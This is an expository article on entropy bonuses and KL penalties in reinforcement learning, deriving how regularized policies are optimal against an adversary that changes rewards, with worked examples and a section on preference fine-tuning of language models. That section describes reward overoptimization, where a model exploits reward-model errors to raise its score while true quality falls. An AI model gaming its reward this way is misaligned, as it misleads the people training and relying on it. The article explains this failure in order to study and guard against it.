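# Entropy and KL Regularization in Reinforcement Learning as Robustness to Wrong Rewards and Dynamics

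## Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and worst-case objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The basic objective includes only the reward, but many methods add a bonus for choosing actions at random (an entropy bonus) or a penalty for departing from a fixed way of behaving (a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler). *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) lists several origins of these terms, including the inference of goals from observed behavior, the treatment of control as probabilistic inference, and exploration. It also lists the claim that an entropy bonus provably solves certain problems in which something disturbs the rewards or the environment.

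### States, actions and returns

At each step, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. For a robot arm, the state might be the positions of its joints and nearby objects, and the action might be a motor command. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state. If that probability depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

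The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later ones. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 when γ is 0.99. Expected return averages over the randomness in both the policy and the dynamics, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximizes it. When the agent sees the full state, some deterministic policy always reaches that maximum. Maximizing expected return then doesn't require random behavior, so any lasting randomness has to come from an extra term in the objective.

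### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that picks each of two actions half the time has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions. If it picks one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats, and if it always picks the same action, the entropy is zero.

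KL divergence compares the policy with a second one, the reference policy π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

With π at 90/10 and π0 at 50/50, the KL divergence is 0.368 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.511, so KL depends on the order and is not a true distance. The penalty in this literature usually puts the agent's policy first, so the average runs over the actions the agent itself takes. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is then large where the new policy puts a lot of probability on actions the reference would rarely take. The penalty is 6.9 nats if the policy always takes an action to which the reference gives one chance in a thousand, but it can be as low as 0.693 if the policy never takes an action that the reference takes half the time. It is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that the reference never takes.

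### The two objectives

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) maximizes

expected sum of [ r(s, a) + β H(π(· | s)) ]

and KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes

expected sum of [ r(s, a) − β KL(π(· | s) ‖ π0(· | s)) ].

The penalty coefficient β sets the price of predictability in the first objective and of departure from π0 in the second. (Many papers write α for it, and some write β for its inverse.)

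When the reference policy is uniform, the two objectives have the same optimum. With n actions, each with reference probability 1/n, KL(π‖π0) = log n − H(π). In the example above, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The two objectives therefore differ by a constant β log n per step, which does not change which policy is best as long as every state offers the same n actions and the policy does not affect episode length. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat MaxEnt RL as one case of KL regularization. *Matryoshka Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) notes that a reference policy can carry prior knowledge about the environment, which a uniform one cannot.

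Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning also use KL, but they penalize the distance between the current policy and its next update. This keeps each training step small without changing the underlying objective. A KL penalty toward a fixed π0 does change the objective, and with it the optimal policy.

### The optimal policy for one step

For a single decision, with no later states to think about, the KL-penalized problem has an exact solution. The objective is

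J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)).

Define a candidate policy

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_a π0(a) exp(r(a)/β),

where Z is there to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r(a) in the objective, and the π0 terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

KL is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the unique best policy. Its score, β log Z, is the soft value, which equals β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. Murphy and Lambert both give essentially this derivation for language models. Multiplying each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizing gives π*, an operation statisticians call exponential tilting.

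Suppose two actions earn rewards of 1 and 0 and the reference policy π0 is 50/50. With β = 1, the optimal policy takes the better action 73% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.731 and its KL penalty is 0.111, so the soft value is 0.620. The better action's share rises to 98% with β = 0.25 and falls to 52.5% with β = 10. The optimal policy also depends on π0. If π0 gives the better action a probability of only 1%, the optimal share is 2.7% at β = 1 and 36% at β = 0.25. If π0 gives it zero probability, the optimal policy never takes it, however large the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z.

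The solution has the same form over many steps. In Hussing and colleagues' formulation, the reward in the exponent is replaced by Q*(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, including later rewards and penalties.

### Preference fine-tuning

The best-known use of the KL penalty today is in training language models on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

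First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using roughly 13,000 training prompts, which produced the supervised model.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The model is fitted so that the difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first to the second. A difference of 1 therefore corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the first response, and adding a constant to every score does not change the fit.

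Third, the researchers trained the supervised model further by reinforcement learning. The reward for each response was its score minus β times the log ratio of the new model's probability for the response to the supervised model's. Averaged over the new model's own responses, that log ratio is KL(π‖π0), where π is the new model and π0 is the supervised model. In practice, the penalty applies to each token (a word or part of one), and the log ratios for the tokens add up to the log ratio for the whole response.

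Ouyang and colleagues use the KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". The reward model's score is a proxy reward. The true reward is how good the response really is, and the reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. This error is not small. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 72.6%. Training favors responses that score well, and a response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert's examples of the resulting outputs include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly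 wrong. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty toward a reference policy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It solves the tilting formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z, where Z cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The policy's own log ratios can therefore replace reward scores in the second-stage fit, and training needs no reinforcement learning.

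### Worst cases

Talk of a "wrong" reward suggests another way to write the problem. Instead of maximizing return under one reward function and one set of dynamics, the designer names a set of possibilities and maximizes the return under the worst of them:

max over π of min over (r̃, p̃) in the set, of the expected sum of r̃(s, a)

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) use a worst-case objective and interpret it as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward r̃ and dynamics p̃ that hurt it most. The robust set is the collection of rewards and dynamics for which a performance guarantee holds. Doing well in the worst case is a stricter requirement than doing well on average over many simulated environments, because an average can hide a severe failure in one of them.

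The set represents possible errors in the reward or the dynamics. For example, a reward model may overrate long answers, or a robot may train in a simulator with too little friction or meet an obstacle that was absent in training.

A small example shows why randomness might help. Two routes lead to a goal, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.6. An adversary who knows the policy, but not which route the agent will draw, may reduce one of the rewards to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning always takes the first route, so its worst case is 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin has a worst case of 0.3. The best possible worst case is 0.375, which requires taking the better route only 37.5% of the time. No entropy bonus produces that policy, because it shifts a uniform policy toward higher reward and so always gives the better route at least half the probability. Randomizing therefore helps against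 this adversary, but the entropy-regularized policy is not the best one. A theorem that calls such a policy robust has to specify the adversary.

### Why people suspected a connection

The informal argument that MaxEnt RL is robust came from robotics. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's tasks, a robot pushes a puck to a goal. Standard reinforcement learning finds one route and always uses it, while MaxEnt RL learns many. If a barrier is placed across the usual route, the standard policy hits it nearly every time, but some of the MaxEnt policy's routes still get through. Several earlier papers had conjectured on similar grounds that MaxEnt policies should be robust, without proving it or specifying what they would be robust to.

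The other argument came from statistics. Suppose a forecaster must announce a probability distribution q, knowing only that the real distribution belongs to some class Γ, and loses −log q(x) when the outcome is x. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that when Γ is closed and convex, under very general conditions, the forecaster minimizes the worst-case expected loss by announcing the member of Γ with the greatest entropy, a connection they trace back to Flemming Topsøe's work of 1979. For a coin of completely unknown bias, announcing 50/50 gives an expected loss of 0.693 nats whatever the bias, while announcing 90/10 can give an expected loss as high as 2.303 nats. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the result to sequences of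 actions in an environment with known dynamics, and Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, used it to help justify a general method of modeling behavior. But these theorems limit the expected loss of someone predicting the agent, and by themselves guarantee nothing about the agent's reward when the reward function is wrong. Grünwald and Dawid are also careful not to recommend either maximum entropy or minimax reasoning, which they say has problems of its own.

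It is unclear whether a KL penalty on the agent's own policy can provide robustness to wrong rewards or dynamics, and if so, to which errors. The penalty is a function of the agent's policy and the reference policy. It contains no estimate of how far off the reward might be, or where, and no list of alternative dynamics. Methods designed for this kind of robustness usually apply the KL term to something other than the policy. In the multiplier criterion of the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, it measures the distance between beliefs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) similarly penalizes an adversary for distorting the distribution of possible rewards. According to the paper, the coefficient on that penalty and the coefficient on the policy's own KL "play distinct roles and need not coincide".

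## How a KL penalty becomes an adversary who changes the reward

A KL penalty is a convex function of the policy, so it equals the maximum of the straight-line functions that lie below it. Each of these functions has the form Σ_a π(a)Δ(a) minus a constant, where Δ(a) can be read as a possible error in the reward for action a. The sum is the expected value of Δ under the policy, so subtracting it from the expected reward is the same as subtracting Δ from r. Subtracting the penalty therefore has the same effect as letting an adversary subtract the most damaging Δ from the rewards, within limits that the constants determine.

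The argument extends to many steps, with some complications, but a single decision shows how it works. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 2 and 1, the reference policy is 50/50, and β = 1. This is the earlier two-action example with 1 added to both rewards, so the optimal policy still takes the better action 73.1% of the time, and the soft value rises from 0.620 to 1.620.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

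The starting point is a formula that bears the names of the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any policy π,

β KL(π‖π0) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] }

Here Δ gives each action a number, positive or negative. E_π averages over the policy's actions, and E_π0 averages over the reference policy's actions.

The proof takes a few lines. Pick any Δ and tilt the reference policy by it:

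π_Δ(a) = π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) / E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]

Now take the logarithm of π/π_Δ, average it under π and multiply by β:

β KL(π‖π_Δ) = β KL(π‖π0) − E_π[Δ] + β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]

The left side is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Whatever Δ is, then, β KL(π‖π0) is at least E_π[Δ] − β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]. The two are equal when π_Δ is the same as π, which happens when Δ = β log(π/π0) plus any constant. (If π never takes some action that π0 does take, Δ has to go to minus infinity there, and the expression approaches its maximum without reaching it.)

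For the optimal policy in the example, Δ = (0.3, −0.5) gives 0.107, just under the true penalty of 0.111, and Δ = (1, 0) gives the penalty exactly.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses the same identity to prove the formula in the opposite direction:

β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] = max over π of { E_π[Δ] − β KL(π‖π0) }

Alquier credits Kullback with the finite case and Donsker and Varadhan with the general one. The right side is the KL-penalized problem from before, with Δ in place of the reward, so the left side is the soft value of Δ. Mathematicians call two functions that determine each other in this way convex conjugates. The formula also holds when the set of actions is infinite. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) states it for general probability distributions and for every function Δ for which E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] is finite.

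### The game

Put the formula into the KL-penalized objective. The minus sign in front of the penalty turns the maximum into a minimum:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] }

The agent wants the policy that makes this as large as possible, so the full problem is

max over π of min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] }

This is a game between the agent and a reward adversary. As with the two earlier routes, the adversary knows the policy but not which action the agent will draw. It subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action, so a positive Δ(a) lowers the reward and a negative one raises it. The second term is the adversary's penalty, which counts in the agent's favor. For every policy, the adversary's best reply makes the total exactly equal to the KL-penalized score.

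*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) introduced this reading of the one-step problem. Bounded rationality is the study of agents that can't evaluate every option before they act. In that literature, the KL term penalizes the information processing that turns a prior policy into a better one. Earlier work had linked the objective to risk-sensitive control and to games, but its relation to adversarial environments was still unclear. Ortega and Lee applied the conjugate transform to the KL term and obtained an adversary who changes the rewards. The method also works for other penalties. With no penalty, the adversary can't change any reward. In Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, where an investor's penalty is quadratic in the portfolio, the adversary's penalty is quadratic too.

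### From a cost to a fixed set

Adding the same constant c to every entry of Δ lowers the agent's expected changed reward by c and raises the adversary's cost by c, so the total stays the same. This is why (1, 0), which is (0.380, −0.620) with 0.620 added to both entries, did as well as any other Δ in the example.

The adversary therefore loses nothing by always choosing the constant that brings the cost to zero, which means E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] = 1. Values below 1 don't help the adversary either, because they leave room to cut every reward a little further. The cost can then disappear from the objective and return as a constraint:

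E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = min of E_π[r − Δ] over all Δ with E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive this constraint slightly differently, as one case in a wider family of divergences. For the KL penalty, the robust set is the same for every policy, because the condition on Δ contains the reference policy and β but not the agent's policy or the reward. The paper writes the set with a subscript π, which suggests that each policy has its own.

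The adversarial interpretation works because the set of changed rewards is the same for every policy. The KL-regularized optimum is therefore the exact solution of an ordinary worst-case problem. Of all policies, it has the highest minimum expected reward over that set. If the set changed with the policy, each policy would face different possible errors, and we would learn little about which was safer by comparing their worst cases.

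The game in Ortega and Lee's paper looks different because their β is the inverse of the one used here and their adversary's penalty is E_π0[exp(Δ/β)], without a logarithm. The constant in Δ matters under an exponential penalty, so only one version of the worst case remains, β log(π/π0) + β log β. The extra term is the same for every action and is zero when β = 1. *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (Birrell, Katsoulakis and Pantazis, 2020) shows that optimizing an exponential version of the formula over all constant shifts produces the logarithmic one. The two games therefore have the same best policy, and their values differ only by a constant.

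### What the guarantee covers

For any Δ in the set, a policy's expected reward after the change is at least its KL-penalized score before the change. Brekelmans and colleagues call this a form of "zero-shot" generalization, since the policy is not trained further on the new rewards.

If the true rewards in the example are 1.7 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 1, then Δ = (0.3, −0.5). The average of exp(Δ) under the reference policy is 0.978, which is inside the limit, and the optimal policy earns 1.646, more than the guaranteed 1.620. If the true rewards are instead 1.7 and 1, the only error is that the better action is overrated by 0.3. The average of exp(Δ) is then 1.175, which is outside the limit. The policy earns 1.512, less than the guaranteed 1.620, even though the error is no larger for either action than in the first case.

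The version with a cost still says something about such cases. For any Δ at all,

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]

When only the better action is overrated, the last term is 0.161, so the policy earns at least 1.459. The logarithm makes this bound tighter than the one from Brekelmans and colleagues, who use β(E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] − 1) instead. Their term equals 0.175 here, which guarantees only 1.445. *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows* (2026) proves that, for every Δ, the logarithmic form gives a lower bound on the KL divergence at least as high as the exponential form's.

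An error that only overrates actions is outside the set if the reference policy sometimes takes one of the overrated actions. This matters in preference fine-tuning, where *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the KL penalty as a guard against the policy exploiting errors in the reward model.

### Cuts require raises

In the example, the constraint says that exp(Δ) must average no more than 1 over the two actions. An unchanged reward contributes exactly 1 to that average. A cut of 0.5 contributes 1.649, so the other action can contribute at most 0.351, and that takes a raise of 1.046. The exchange rate gets worse as the cut grows:

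| Cut to the better action | Smallest raise to the other action |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.111 |
| 0.380 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 1.046 |
| 0.68 | 3.645 |
| 0.693 (log 2) or more | no raise is large enough |

The limit exists because raising an action's reward, even enormously, can only reduce that action's contribution to zero. In general, the adversary can't cut the reward of action a by more than β log(1/π0(a)).

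The adversary who could remove the reward of either of two routes and leave the other alone would violate this constraint at every value of β. The adversary here is weaker, because it must raise the reward of actions the agent neglects in order to lower the reward of those it favors. Since the exponential function is convex, the constraint also implies that Δ averages zero or less under the reference policy, so the adversary can never lower the reference policy's expected reward.

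How much the adversary must raise one action's reward to cut another's depends on how often the reference policy π0 takes each action. Suppose that π0 takes one action 1% of the time and the other 99%, still with β = 1. The adversary can cut the rare action's reward by 2 if it raises the common action's reward by only 0.067, and the limit on the cut is 4.6. If π0 never takes an action, that action drops out of the constraint and the adversary can cut its reward without limit, which corresponds to an infinite KL penalty. The guarantee therefore covers the largest reward cuts for actions that π0 rarely takes, but an agent that favors those actions incurs a larger penalty.

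### The worst case and indifference

The proof of the Donsker–Varadhan formula has already identified the adversary's best reply to a given policy. It is

Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π0(a))

with no added constant, because exp(Δ/β) is then π/π0, which averages exactly 1 under π0. The adversary cuts the reward of each action that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the rewards of those it takes less often. Four policies for the example compare as follows:

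| Chance of the better action | Expected reward before changes | Worst Δ | Changed rewards | Guaranteed expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 | 0.693, and an unlimited raise | 1.307, and no upper limit | 1.307 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 0.588, −1.609 | 1.412, 2.609 | 1.532 |
| 73.1% (optimal) | 1.731 | 0.380, −0.620 | 1.620, 1.620 | 1.620 |
| 50% (reference) | 1.5 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1.5 |

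The deterministic policy has the highest expected reward if the rewards are right, but the lowest guaranteed reward if they may be wrong. Since the agent never takes the second action, the adversary can raise that action's reward as far as necessary without increasing the agent's expected reward. This lets it cut the first action's reward by the maximum amount. The adversary can't lower the reference policy's expected reward, but that policy doesn't take into account that the first action is probably better.

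Only the optimal policy makes the two changed rewards equal. Solving the tilting formula for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β log Z. The first term on the right is the worst Δ, so r(a) − Δ(a) equals the soft value, β log Z, for every action that the reference policy can take. Conversely, if r − Δ is the same for all actions, rearranging the equation gives back the tilting formula, so the policy must be optimal. With the 90% policy, the changed reward is 1.412 for the first action and 2.609 for the second, so the agent would have done better to take the second more often.

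Game theorists call this property indifference. Ortega and Lee proved it for the one-step game by a different argument. They first showed that the order of the two players' choices can be reversed, so that the agent moves second. The agent then puts all its probability on the actions with the highest changed reward. If it never took some action, the adversary's best reply would be to raise that action's reward without limit. That action would then have the highest changed reward, which contradicts the agent's leaving it out. So the agent takes every action, and all actions must have the same changed reward.

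The constraint gives a shorter proof that the order doesn't matter. Let the adversary move first and try to keep every changed reward at or below some ceiling v. That requires Δ(a) ≥ r(a) − v for each action, and the cheapest way to manage it is to set Δ(a) = r(a) − v exactly. The constraint then becomes E_π0[exp((r − v)/β)] ≤ 1, or

v ≥ β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]

The lowest possible ceiling is the soft value, which is 1.620 in the example. Regardless of who moves first, the agent can guarantee itself this amount and the adversary can keep it from getting more. The strategies that achieve this form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

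Every policy, including the deterministic one, earns 1.620 against the adversary's equilibrium choice. But if the agent switched to the deterministic policy, the adversary would respond differently, and the agent's guarantee would fall to 1.307. Ortega and Lee therefore explain random policies as protection, because spreading probability over several actions limits what the adversary can gain by cutting the reward of any one of them.

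### A weaker penalty

Reducing β from 1 to 0.25 shrinks the set of allowed Δ to a quarter of its size in every direction, because the constraint depends on Δ only through Δ/β. The original set is convex and contains Δ = 0, so the smaller set lies inside it. The largest possible cut to either action's reward falls from 0.693 to 0.173. A cut of 0.1 to one action's reward now requires raising the other's by 0.169 instead of 0.111.

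The optimal policy takes the better action 98.2% of the time. The worst Δ is (0.169, −0.831), which makes both changed rewards 1.831. The adversary cuts the better action's reward by less than before but raises the second action's reward by more, because the agent now takes the second action so rarely that raising its reward adds very little to the agent's expected reward.

The guarantee rose from 1.620 to 1.831 only because the adversary became weaker. Against the original adversary, with β = 1, the new policy guarantees only 1.379. Brekelmans and colleagues make the same point about a small grid world in which an agent collects a reward pill and avoids water. Strong regularization protects the agent against larger reward cuts but lowers its regularized score.

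They also plot the robust set for two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. When the penalty is strong, the boundary of the set is nearly a straight line, so the adversary can trade cuts for raises at an almost constant rate set by the reference policy's probabilities. In the limit of large β, the only remaining constraint is that Δ average no more than zero under π0, and the agent's best reply is π0. As the penalty weakens, the boundary bends toward a right angle. In the limit of small β, the adversary can't cut any reward, so the agent can safely take the best action every time. Between these extremes, the slope of the boundary at the worst-case point gives the ratio of the optimal policy's two action probabilities.

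Randomizing helps less as the set shrinks. With β = 1, the optimal policy guarantees 0.313 more than the deterministic policy. With β = 0.25, the deterministic policy guarantees 1.827, which is less than 0.005 below the optimal policy's guarantee.

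## Reward robustness over many steps, and why entropy and KL differ

The one-step argument works because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Over many steps, expected return is generally not linear in them, because the policy also affects which states the agent reaches. Suppose an agent starts in state A, where the reward is 0, and at each step can stay there or move to state B, where the reward is 1 per step and which it can't leave. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and we multiply returns by 1 − γ so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1. Always staying gives a return of 0, and always moving gives 0.9. Moving with probability 0.5 at each step gives 0.818, but if return were linear it would give 0.45, the average of 0 and 0.9.

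### The occupancy measure

The problem becomes linear again if we describe behavior by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The shares add up to 1, and the scaled return is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a). In the example, averaging the occupancy measures of the two deterministic policies puts 55% of the time in A and 45% in B, which earns exactly 0.45. The policy with that occupancy measure moves 9.1% of the time.

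Not every set of shares is possible. The time spent in a state has to match the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states:

Σ_a μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ν0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)

Here ν0(s) is the probability of starting in s. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. Dividing μ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives back the policy.

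Over many steps, the KL penalty is the average of the KL divergences in each state, weighted by how much time the agent spends there. This average is a convex function of μ, so return minus penalty is concave in μ. The conjugate argument from the one-step case therefore applies with μ in place of π.

### A theorem for any concave objective

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general result of this kind. Let R(μ) be any concave objective that satisfies a mild continuity condition. Then

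max over μ of R(μ) = min over r̃ of { G(r̃) + C(r̃) },

where G(r̃) is the highest ordinary return that any policy can earn under the reward r̃. The adversary picks r̃ to make G small, but it pays a cost

C(r̃) = max over μ of { R(μ) − Σ μ(s, a) r̃(s, a) },

and this maximum includes measures that no policy could produce.

The proof first writes R(μ) as the minimum over r̃ of Σ μ r̃ + C(r̃), which is possible because a concave function is the minimum of the straight-line functions above it. This turns the left side into a game in which the agent picks μ and the adversary then picks r̃. By a 1953 theorem of Ky Fan, the adversary can pick first without changing the game's value, because the expression is linear in μ and convex in r̃ and the set of occupancy measures is compact. The agent then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward, and its maximum return is G(r̃).

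The objective doesn't need to include a reward. In imitation learning, for example, R can be minus the divergence between the agent's behavior and an expert's. The adversary then has to keep the reward high where the expert goes.

For return minus a penalty, the cost depends only on Δ = r − r̃. Husain and colleagues work it out for soft actor-critic, a popular MaxEnt algorithm, as

β × max over s of { E_π0[exp(Δ(s, ·)/β)] − 1 },

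with a uniform π0. Only the most expensive state counts. Once the adversary has paid for a change in one state, it can make equally expensive changes in all the others for free.

The paper also proves that the regularized policy is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward r* without regularization. At the solution, R(μ*) = G(r*) + C(r*), and by the definition of C, C(r*) is at least R(μ*) − Σ μ* r*. So Σ μ* r* is at least G(r*), the most any policy can earn under r*.

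Husain and colleagues call this striking, since it means that a regularized policy still maximizes some reward. But they also show that, for a KL penalty, the adversary's reward has the form

r*(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

for some function V of the state. Along any path, the discounted sum of these rewards telescopes to V at the starting state. Every policy therefore earns the same under r*, and every policy is optimal for it. This is the many-step version of indifference. Being optimal for r* does not set the regularized policy apart from any other, but having the highest guaranteed return does.

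### The adversary's limits in each state

In Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis, the adversary must satisfy the one-step constraint, E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, separately in each state. A policy's worst case is again Δ(s, a) = β log(π(a | s)/π0(a | s)). For the optimal policy, this equals the action's advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the state's soft value, calculated from the long-run values Q* instead of immediate rewards. The adversary therefore cuts the rewards of actions with a positive advantage and raises those of actions with a negative advantage.

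In a two-step example, the agent first chooses between stopping for a reward of 1.5 and continuing for no immediate reward. If it continues, it faces the earlier choice between rewards of 2 and 1. β is 1, rewards are not discounted, and the reference policy is 50/50 in both states.

| State and action | Reward | Long-run value | Optimal probability | Worst Δ | Changed reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
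| First: continue | 0 | 1.620 | 53.0% | 0.058 | −0.058 |
| First: stop | 1.5 | 1.5 | 47.0% | −0.062 | 1.562 |
| Second: better action | 2 | 2 | 73.1% | 0.380 | 1.620 |
| Second: worse action | 1 | 1 | 26.9% | −0.620 | 1.620 |

In the first state, the changed reward is 1.562 for stopping and −0.058 for continuing, but continuing also gains 1.620 from later steps, so the two totals are equal. Over many steps, then, the adversary equalizes long-run values, not immediate rewards.

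The example also shows that a deterministic policy can lose more to the adversary as the number of steps grows. Continuing and then taking the better action earns 2 if the rewards are right, but the adversary can cut each of the two rewards by 0.693. This policy therefore guarantees only 0.614, while the optimal regularized policy guarantees 1.562.

In the grid world of Brekelmans and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 5 for picking up the pill, −1 for stepping in water and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. The reference policy chooses uniformly among four moves, so the adversary can't cut a move's reward by more than β log 4, or about 1.39β. The researchers trained policies at three regularization strengths and mapped the worst-case reward changes. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary cuts the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up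 or down toward the water. With the weakest regularization, the agent's policy is nearly deterministic. The researchers confirmed that each policy was optimal by checking that, in every square, Q(s, a) − Δ(s, a) was the same for all four moves.

### Errors that affect whole states

The constraint applies to each state separately, so the adversary can't offset reward cuts in one state with increases in another. As in the one-step problem, it can't cut every action's reward in a state either. A reward function that overrates an entire region of the environment is therefore outside the robust set, however strong the regularization.

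Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on altered rewards and tested it on the true ones. In a pendulum swing-up task, they added a random amount, averaging 5, to every reward of −5 or less. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they added about 3 to every reward of zero or less. In both tasks, some entropy regularization gave better results on the true rewards than none, but too much made them worse. A coefficient of 1 was too high for the pendulum, and 2.5 was too high for HalfCheetah.

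These alterations only overrate actions, so they violate the constraint wherever they apply. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement. Husain and colleagues mention that regularization can also smooth the objective and stabilize training. Either effect could produce the same pattern without robustness to wrong rewards.

A penalty on the occupancy measure gives the adversary more freedom. If the penalty is β KL(μ‖μ0), where μ0 is a reference occupancy measure, a single constraint covers all the states together:

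Σ μ0(s, a) exp(Δ(s, a)/β) ≤ 1

The adversary can now cut every reward in one state if it raises rewards elsewhere, so the guarantee covers some errors that affect whole states. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the conjugate argument to a related bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its time over many states. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move toward regularizers that protect against global patterns of error, and credits state entropy with better robustness to spatially correlated errors.

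### Other divergences

KL belongs to the family of α-divergences, which become KL(π‖π0) as α approaches 1 and KL(π0‖π) as α approaches 0. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to the whole family. The worst-case change at the optimum is still the advantage, but an extra term can appear for actions the policy never takes.

That exception arises because some α-divergences allow the policy to drop an action completely. With α = 2, the penalty is

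(β/2) × ( Σ_a π(a)²/π0(a) − 1 ).

In their worked example, the rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, the reference policy is 50/50 and β is 0.1. The optimal policy always takes the first action. Its penalty is 0.05, which leaves a guaranteed reward of 1.05. The adversary changes the rewards to 1.05 and 0.95, so the agent still strictly prefers the first action instead of being indifferent between the two.

A KL penalty with the same coefficient gives a different policy, which takes the first action 95.3% of the time, and the adversary changes both rewards to 1.036. The divergence therefore determines whether protection against wrong rewards requires random behavior. Here the α = 2 adversary can lower a deterministic policy's reward by only 0.05, compared with 0.069 for the KL adversary.

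### Eysenbach and Levine's reward theorem

Eysenbach and Levine start from the entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Their Theorem 4.1, with β = 1, equates a policy's MaxEnt score with its worst-case return over a set of rewards. For discrete actions, the set contains every r̃ for which

E_π[ Σ_t log Σ_a exp(r(s_t, a) − r̃(s_t, a)) ] ≤ ε,

where ε is some positive constant. The theorem assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability.

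The constraint averages over the states that the policy visits, so the set of allowed rewards depends on the policy, and the adversary can move some of its budget from one state to another. It gains nothing by doing so, because cutting every reward in a state by c uses c of the budget and lowers the return by c on each visit. A separate limit for each state gives the same worst case and has the advantage of being fixed in advance.

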